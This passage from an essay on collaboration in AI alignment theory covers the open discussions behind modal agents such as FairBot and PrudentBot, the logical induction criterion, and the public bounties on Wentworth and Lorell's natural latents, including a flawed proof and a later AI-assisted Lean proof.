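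At level 0, FairBot cooperates with its copy because "the copy provably cooperates" is automatically true. At level 1 it cooperates because the copy cooperated at level 0, and the same happens at every later level. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, but DefectBot defects at that level, so FairBot defects from level 1 onwards.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

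1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition ignores level 0 because of the added axiom. Against CooperateBot, it therefore holds at levels 0 and 1, where there is nothing to check. It fails at level 2 because CooperateBot cooperated with DefectBot at level 1. The table gives the first program's move in each match.

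| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
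| PrudentBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The same method shows why PrudentBot needs the stronger system. If the second condition used plain PA, it would include level 0, where PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot would therefore fail its own test and defect against its copy from level 1 on.

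Anyone who has learned the rule can fill in such a table in a few minutes. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the paper's authors, also wrote a program that does it. Someone who proposed a new modal agent could therefore find out almost immediately how it would play against the known ones, without having to persuade anyone.

### How the ideas passed between people

Vladimir Slepnev, evidently the LessWrong user cousin_it, was the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself. In 2010 he posted two puzzles in *AI cooperation in practice*. In the harder one, each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that both will return the same move. This made precise Eliezer Yudkowsky's informal strategy of cooperating only with an opponent who cooperates exactly when you do. Slepnev thought he could prove that the programs would cooperate, but he had studied the subject for only four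 days. He hoped that even if his proof was wrong, someone else would find the right answer.

At another user's request, Cousin it wrote out the proofs on the site's wiki, and readers went through them in the comments. One asked whether the limits on proof length might contradict each other. Another got stuck on the first step, and a third asked why the same argument would not make a program return 2 instead of 1. *AI cooperation in practice* describes a program that first looks for a proof that it returns 1, and looks for a proof that it returns 2 only if the first search fails. To prove that the program returns 2, the formal system would have to prove that the first search fails, and hence that the system itself is consistent.

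A reader, evidently Vladimir Nesov, generalised the idea to a program that would list the possible pairs of moves from best to worst for itself and try to prove each in turn. Somebody who feared the question was naive pointed out that this has the same flaw, since the program reaches the second pair only if its first search fails. Someone replied that it was "a bit disturbing" that nobody had noticed sooner. Others then tried to fix this by giving the searches different length limits. These exchanges are very close to what Gowers wanted from Polymath, because people posted half-formed ideas and others quickly found faults in them.

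The check was quick only for people who knew some logic. One commenter argued at length from misreadings of theorems by Gödel and Tarski, and another complained that mistaken criticisms were getting more votes than the correct replies.

Slepnev continued to work in public. He posted a model of decision-making that used an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* then pointed out that the model implicitly assumed the oracle could always tell which of two utilities is larger. In 2012 he posted sections of a planned paper as *loebian cooperation version 2*. A reader noticed that joining two proofs of N symbols each takes 2N symbols plus a few more to connect them, and Slepnev suggested a more general bound that would cover this.

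Researchers moved from these posts to modal agents at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in Berkeley in April 2013. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the authors, had earlier described an agent called Masquerade on LessWrong. It did almost everything he wanted but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. He reports that the group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff wrote their program for evaluating matches. They then used the program to find PrudentBot.

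The paper includes Slepnev's proof with his permission and thanks 15 people by name, as well as readers of LessWrong. LaVictoire's post lists 16 earlier posts by four users as further reading. The six authors came from more than one organisation. In a workshop version (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), only Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky give MIRI as their affiliation.

This is good evidence that people in agent foundations have built on each other's results, since others used Slepnev's proof as a module. It is weaker evidence that an open thread would have been enough, because the work took about three years, compared with six weeks for the main discussion in Polymath1, and the authors developed the general framework in person. As in Polymath1, a few people supplied most of the ideas.

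After LaVictoire announced the preprint, newcomers could contribute theorems in the comments. One reader defined UnfairBot, which cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent defects against UnfairBot, and claimed that no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. Somebody replied that PrudentBot can, but withdrew this after reading a short proof that UnfairBot defects against PrudentBot. The general claim also has a short proof. At level 0 every □ statement is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. FairBot cooperates with the agent only if that move is cooperation, and UnfairBot only if it is defection.

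The method also caught the authors' own mistakes. One author was asked whether PrudentBots that use formal systems of different strength cooperate, said yes, and then posted a correction. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because the first would need PA+1 to prove its own consistency.

### Which agent is best

The table shows what each program does, but not which program a player should submit. Barasz and colleagues could not find a satisfactory definition of the best modal agent and describe three obstacles.

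The most direct obstacle to an optimal modal agent is that an opponent can reward or punish any behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot and FairBot do badly against TrollBot because they sensibly refuse to cooperate with DefectBot. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other against all opponents, unless the opponents are limited to a specially chosen set.

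Some opponents also start cooperating too late for a given agent. WaitFairBot, which has a version for each number K, defects at levels 0 to K, as DefectBot does, and afterwards cooperates only if the opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. If K is large enough, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot will start defecting before level K, so the two end up defecting against each other. An agent that waited longer before defecting would fail in the same way against a version with a larger K.

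The third obstacle is that modal agents cannot distinguish programs that behave alike. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that recognised FairBot's exact code could exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot. Modal agents cannot do this, because JustBot and FairBot make the same moves against every program.

Barasz and colleagues respond that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against more natural opponents. They have no formal account of what makes an opponent natural.

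Readers also disagreed about simpler cases. One proposed an agent that defects if it can prove a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if it can prove that both players will make the same move. It is unexploitable and, by the reader's calculation, cooperates with itself and defects against CooperateBot. But a theorem in the paper shows that an agent like this, which never checks how its opponent plays against a third program, cannot both defect against CooperateBot and get FairBot to cooperate.

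The reader accepted the theorem and blamed FairBot. At level 0 FairBot cooperates with everyone, so the best response is to defect. FairBot then defects at all later levels in response to a move the reader considered rational. The reply was that a good decision theory ought to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot, and another reader asked, "Why?" They all agreed on the moves, but the theorem could not settle whether cooperation with FairBot should be a requirement.

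Whether a program should exploit CooperateBot is a similar question. Barasz and colleagues considered the objection that cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates might be a virtue. Their counterexample is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could have mutated into something worse but did not, so under suitable payoffs it has "cooperated". Few people would feel obliged to spread it in return. The example works well for things without interests of their own. If the player cares about the opponent's welfare, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

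Another commenter thought CliqueBot was better. In a population of FairBots, a few could mutate into CooperateBots without penalty, since FairBots cooperate with them. Once there were enough CooperateBots, DefectBots could exploit them and take over. A population of identical CliqueBots would defect against the first mutant. This is a reasonable objection to FairBot, but the paper's objection to CliqueBot is also about populations. If there are several incompatible cliques, each defects against all the others. Which program does better depends on the starting population and how mutations occur, which the game doesn't specify.

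### What a decision theory would need

LaVictoire hoped the work would lead to an implementation of a decision theory. A general theory would need to specify what would have happened if a program had chosen differently, and provability logic does not provide this.

Suppose a program is designed to reward reciprocity by cooperating whenever it can prove that its opponent will make the same move. By Löb's theorem, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. It can then prove "if I defect, CooperateBot defects", because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. But the player wants to know whether CooperateBot's move really depends on the program's, and it does not.

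If a program's code fixes its choice, it is logically impossible for the program to choose differently. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call reasoning about such impossible choices counterpossible and argue that decision theory needs it. They discuss one approach that uses graphs and one that uses proof search. Functional decision theory, a later proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares, still does not explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under an impossible supposition. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, though he notes that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge it as the main open question. He also asks why they use an impossible supposition at all, when the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a given choice, which is possible.

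This part of agent foundations is more like the 2014 thread on moral uncertainty. People can work out what a proposed theory recommends in an example, but to judge the recommendation they need to agree on what counts as a good decision.

### Other games and practical programs

Barasz and colleagues also listed more definite problems, such as games with more than two players. Two programs can agree to cooperate fairly easily, but three programs dividing a prize by majority vote may have many possible agreements and no obvious way to choose one. Using probabilities instead of proofs causes similar difficulties. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it predicts for its opponent. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, and there is no obvious way to turn it into something like PrudentBot.

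A more practical objection is that searching through proofs takes far too long. In the comments on his announcement, LaVictoire apparently advised against entering such a program in a tournament then under way on LessWrong, because it would run out of time before finding the proof it needed. Modal agents could avoid the search by calculating the result directly, as the evaluation program does, but only against opponents presented as modal agents. Barasz and colleagues claimed only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible. They noted that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial too.

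One commenter suggested returning to simulation. A program called MimicBot simulates its opponent but has a small chance of stopping at each stage, so the chain of simulations almost certainly ends. Researchers are still working on program equilibria of this kind. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses two papers on the topic, one of which he wrote with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer to characterise simulation-based equilibria.

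FairBot is also still in use. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation with itself from Löb's theorem and uses this to show that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. On LessWrong, *Yet More Modal Combat* uses a weak and a strong proof system to build an agent that is meant to defect against CooperateBot without considering a third program. Neither contribution required agreement about which agent is best.

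### Logical induction

Agent foundations has also produced a result in which the definition was the main advance. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, addresses how confident to be in unproved mathematical statements. It states a single criterion and derives a number of desirable properties from it, rather than starting with a list of such properties (for example, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1) and looking for a method that has them all.

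The criterion treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents 75 per cent confidence. Prices can change every day, while a separate process gradually proves more statements. A trader is a rule for buying and selling based on the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, explains that a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with what the process has proved so far. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

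Suppose that every day the market prices a new statement and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one will be worth $1, so the trader makes 20 cents a day without risk, and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor cannot keep setting prices that allow this.

The criterion also forces the market to learn from patterns. Suppose a simple rule generates an endless list of provable statements, but the market prices each one at 50 cents until its proof arrives. A trader can buy a share in one statement, wait for the proof, and then buy a share in the next. It never risks more than 50 cents and makes 50 cents each time. To avoid exploitation, the market must eventually give such statements high prices before anyone has proved them.

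A researcher can thus refute a proposed method by finding one efficient trader that exploits it, and everybody can check the trader's profits. The criterion gives researchers a fixed target, which the work on modal agents never had for its best agent. But it concerns only the long run, so a market could set absurd prices for a million days and still qualify if it set sensible ones afterwards. According to the 2017 account, logical induction is only a partial solution.

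Other researchers can use the criterion without knowing how Garrabrant and his co-authors arrived at it. But they can't tell from the finished definition whether it came from one person's idea or from many small corrections. The discussions that led to FairBot and PrudentBot are therefore better evidence about whether strangers can work together in agent foundations.

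## Natural latents and the dependence on one researcher's framing

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, have revised their central definition in public and offered cash for help with it, whereas readers of the logical induction paper first saw its criterion in finished form. Wentworth and Lorell study when two agents that observe the same world will divide it into the same concepts. If an AI system had an internal variable that matched what people mean by "tree", for example, people could refer to that variable when instructing the system. Their candidate for such a variable is the natural latent, which was their main focus in 2023 and 2024, according to *The Plan*, their 2025 research update.

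### Two records of one coin

A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the results, then makes a second record of another 1,000 flips. The latent is the coin's chance of landing heads. It is natural because the two records are independent of each other once that chance is known, and because either record alone is enough to estimate it closely.

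1. Mediation: given the latent, the observed parts are independent. Anyone who knows that the chance of heads is 70 per cent expects about 700 heads in the second record, whatever the first one contains.
2. Redundancy: any one part is enough to recover the latent. If the first record has 700 heads, the chance of heads is probably within two or three percentage points of 70 per cent, and the second record leads to nearly the same estimate.

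*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the same example with a die and adds that the latent is essentially unique. The reason is easiest to see when both properties hold exactly. Suppose Λ and M are both natural latents, and someone knows Λ but not M. Each record reveals M, so seeing the first would help them predict the second. But the records are independent given Λ, so this is impossible, and anyone who knows Λ must also know M. By the same argument, anyone who knows M must also know Λ. Two agents that each find a natural latent have therefore found the same one, though they may call it by different names.

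For the coin, redundancy is only approximate, because a second record improves the estimate a little. Wentworth and Lorell measure such errors in bits. Let X and Y be the two records. I(A; B | C) is how much someone who already knows C learns about A from B, on average, and H(A | C) is how uncertain someone who knows only C is about A. Wentworth and Lorell's two versions of the definition have different redundancy requirements.

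- Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if I(X; Y | Λ), I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y) are all at most ε.
- Λ is a deterministic natural latent with error ε if I(X; Y | Λ), H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y) are all at most ε.

In the stochastic version, the second record must add little to what the first one reveals about Λ, while in the deterministic version the first record must determine Λ almost completely. The coin's exact bias fails this stricter test, since 1,000 flips are too few to distinguish 70.0 from 70.1 per cent. Rounding the bias to the nearest 10 per cent would mostly fix this but would weaken mediation. Someone who knows only that the bias is between 65 and 75 per cent, and then sees 740 heads in the first record, should expect more than 700 in the second.

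### The first bounty

Deterministic latents are simpler to reason about, but theorems about them would apply less widely if they were much rarer than stochastic ones. In *$500 Bounty Problem*, posted in April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with a similar error, such as 2ε or 3ε. They offered $500 for a proof and said they might pay part of that sum for a counterexample.

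The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are zero. Suppose two people each pick a random word from the same randomly chosen language, and no word belongs to two languages. The language is a deterministic natural latent, because either word reveals it. The language together with an unrelated coin toss is a stochastic natural latent, because neither word gives any information about the toss. Dropping the toss leaves the deterministic latent. Every exact case has this form, but in approximate cases such as the biased coin, it's much less clear what to drop.

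Readers discussed this in the comments much as Polymath participants might have. One imagined 32 coins, each with a five-digit binary label for its bias, and two records of 200 flips. The reader suggested keeping only the first digit, which shows whether the bias is above or below one half. Someone replied that either record reveals the first digit, but knowing it does not make the records independent, so a proof would require finding the right number of digits to keep. Somebody else plotted the 32 coins and confirmed that 200 flips are too few to identify the label reliably.

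The people who posed the problem were sometimes wrong about it too. They advised one reader against building the latent directly from the observed data, then decided that this approach was probably right.

AI systems were of limited use at this stage. One reader outlined a possible proof and gave it to Google's Gemini, which could not complete it. Another posted a possible counterexample, with calculations by two AI models, in which several candidate latents had errors above 5ε. Someone found a false statement in it, which the poster said was a human mistake. A commenter later found a latent for the same example with an error of only about 2.5ε, but added that worse examples seemed easy to find.

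### A proof that failed

On 22 August 2025, after spending most of four months on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They closed the $500 bounty.

The first step of the proof replaces the latent with a random guess based on one record. In the coin example, this step discards the true bias and draws a new value from those that fit the second record. The new value depends only on that record, so one redundancy condition now holds exactly. The proof needed the other errors to grow by no more than a constant factor. The second step improves the new latent as far as possible and merges values that lead to the same predictions, which leaves a deterministic latent.

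Wentworth and Lorell expected to largely abandon stochastic latents as a result. In September they published *Natural Latents*, a rewrite of a paper from the previous year. They called the old version mediocre, mainly because it used stochastic latents and so they had to attach a confusing caveat to everything.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project with Dovetail, an agent foundations research group. The proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to study it and improve its constant instead. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) reports that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days verifying it.

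The flaw was in the first step, which relied on an approximation that works when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. The proof made the difference between them small by shrinking both, but this doesn't bring their ratio close to 1. For example, 0.0002 and 0.0001 differ by very little, but one is twice the other. Harwood and Gillen found a case that violated the claimed bound, and with Lorell's help they showed the error could grow without limit.

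The false proof had been public for about seven weeks. Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar counterexamples in their own calculations but dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen or Harwood also assumed a numerical error at first and spent a full day looking for a bug. Checking the whole argument was slow, as it was in Polymath1.

Wentworth and Lorell, who had posed the problem, wrote in the comments that the flaw in their proof had a more than 80 per cent chance of being fatal for a large part of their theory. They considered changing how they measured error, and Lorell (2025) soon proved that the first step does work with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are. Harwood and Gillen, the outsiders, saw less need to change the original statement, because in their searches the best deterministic error had always stayed within twice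 the best stochastic error.

By January 2026 Harwood and Gillen had still not proved the conjecture, but they had evidence for it. In their simplest case, X and Y are fair bits that usually agree. A latent that never changes satisfies both redundancy conditions but leaves X and Y correlated. A latent that copies X satisfies mediation, but Y does not quite determine it. If the bits disagree 11 per cent of the time, each of these latents has an error of about half a bit. The best stochastic latent had a smaller total error, but the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times as large. They nearly had a proof for this case.

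They hoped to extend the approach by comparing stochastic latents with these simple ones. A reader pointed out an obstacle. Suppose X and Y are 2k-bit strings that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant latent and both copying latents each have an error of k bits.

### The second bounty

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had offered another $500 for a proof of a stronger conjecture about variables they call redunds, which satisfy redundancy but not necessarily mediation. The conjecture is that there is always a maximal redund, one that contains nearly all the information about X and Y that any other redund contains. A sufficiently good proof would also have earned the first bounty.

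A reader named Grisha Pochuev posted a counterexample to the version in which the errors may grow only by a constant factor. Let X be a random string of n bits, and let Y be a copy of X, except that Y is blank with probability ε. Each bit of X is a redund with error ε, because Y reveals it unless Y is blank. A maximal redund would have to contain nearly all of these bits.

If the redund keeps the bits when Y is blank, its error is about nε, and n can be arbitrarily large. Pochuev's comment mentions only this possibility. The redund could instead go blank whenever Y does, but then X does not determine whether the redund is blank. When ε is 1 per cent, that uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, or 8 times ε. When ε is one in a million, it is about 21 times ε. The ratio keeps growing as ε shrinks, so no constant multiple of ε can bound the error.

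Some useful version of the conjecture could still hold. In the second case the error still shrinks to zero with ε, only more slowly. Wentworth and Lorell had asked for errors that were "ideally" small constant multiples of ε, and had reserved the right to decide how much a counterexample was worth. Pochuev asked for their assessment.

### A proof found with AI

In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof of the first conjecture. He had spent about a month getting AI models to formalise and prove it in Lean. The proof shows that, for variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell thought the proof was too ugly to write out in prose.

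Somebody still had to check that the formal statement matched the conjecture. One reader had already written an independent formal version without AI, and derived it from Lorell's result with a little extra code. This was a stronger check than asking another AI model to look over the proof, as other readers had done.

Readers then worked on the constant, as Polymath8's participants had worked on the bound on prime gaps. One reader used Anthropic's Fable model to lower it from 1,771 to 698, and it later fell to 96. A further Lean proof reportedly shows that it cannot be below 1.948. Another reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observed variables, noticed that the result covered a weaker kind of latent than intended, and then extended it again.

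One reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent does at least as well on mediation as the stochastic one. Somebody replied with a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. It uses two fair bits, X and Y, that usually agree, and a stochastic latent that reveals X in 1 per cent of cases and otherwise reveals nothing. This latent does slightly better on mediation than a constant one. A deterministic latent can match it only by depending on X or Y all the time, which makes the redundancy error at least 100 times as large as the stochastic latent's. The reader agreed and started looking for a weaker version of the theorem.

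After the new proof, Lorell still wanted a constant between 2 and 5 and a proof that people could understand. A commenter suspected that if the true constant is about 2, a proof with a constant of 500 would not explain why the conjecture is true. The reader who had asked for the stronger theorem had used a lot of computing power on the problem, but did not think it particularly important for the wider research programme.

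### Whether alignment researchers build on each other's work

In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that adding people does little to speed up the field, whereas if researchers stacked, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that each new researcher with a strong vision sets off in a new direction, so Wentworth's arrival did not speed up Christiano or Yudkowsky. Soares granted that such a researcher sometimes finds one or two others who see things the same way. His own response to Wentworth is consistent with his argument. After studying Wentworth's work, he praised the intuitions behind it but found the technical ideas underwhelming.

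The bounties show that people's contributions can add up within one research programme. Harwood and Gillen found an error that Wentworth and Lorell had missed, and readers made the constant in the final theorem about 18 times smaller. But all of these contributors worked with Wentworth and Lorell's definitions. Soares's main claim is about researchers who have their own programmes, and the bounties provide no example of one such researcher speeding up another.

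Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth argues that they choose problems they can make progress on and avoid the hard ones that matter. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD who could work out for themselves how to approach those hard problems.

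A bounty is open to the same criticism, because its problem must be precise enough for a stranger to settle. Wentworth and Lorell cared about their inequality because proving it would let them use the simpler definition without losing generality. Someone could try to win the $500 without checking that reason. The contest therefore tested whether people could prove the inequality, but not whether they could have recognised that it was worth proving.

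A participant in a 2026 discussion said more bluntly that pointing mathematicians at the problem does not work. This may be true of alignment as a whole, where newcomers would first have to choose the definitions. When Wentworth and Lorell pointed people at a single inequality, they got a refutation of their own proof, useful numerical evidence and better constants. The eventual proof still took 16 months from the announcement of the bounty, and it came from one of the people who had posed the problem.

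*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), a dialogue between researchers, is more hopeful. Participants in the dialogue and its comments suggest that people can name the field's important problems and attack them from several viewpoints. Natural latents support the first claim, since Wentworth and Lorell turned a question about shared concepts into statements that others could work on. They are weaker support for the second, because people applied different methods (information theory, numerical searches and formal proof) to the same definition. A better example would be two groups who started from different accounts of what a concept is and found that they needed the same theorem.

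It is also hard to tell who else could have posed the original conjecture. The conjecture compares two definitions from Wentworth and Lorell's theory, so an outsider would have had no reason to ask about it before they published those definitions. Readers later proposed new questions, including the extension to more variables and the stronger version that Claude refuted. Outsiders who had the definitions could therefore pose the next question, not just solve a problem set for them. A bounty cannot test whether any of them could have supplied the definitions.

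### Evaluating a framing

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than empirical work. People can often test an empirical claim with an experiment, but they have to rely much more on judging arguments when they evaluate a conceptual one. Alignment experts also disagree widely about which existing work is good. This matters to Carlsmith because people may soon want AI systems to do alignment research, and they would need to recognise bad research.

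Evaluating the first bounty involved judging whether the proof was correct and whether natural latents are a good account of concepts. Checking the proof took people weeks in 2025 and could be done mechanically in Lean in 2026, but Lean could not help with the second question. A reader who accepts the theorem can still agree with Soares about the programme. Carlsmith's argument applies mainly to the second question. Wentworth and Lorell have a similar concern, and *The Plan* predicts that even with AI help, their progress will depend mostly on human understanding, partly because somebody has to tell real progress from "slop".

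They do have a way to test the framing against something other than their own intuitions. They argue that if abstraction is natural, their mathematics should describe ordinary physical systems. Researchers could also search datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes doing to find stochastic latents. If the searches kept finding variables that people already have words for, that would support the definition in a way no proof could. Neither bounty was for work of this kind.
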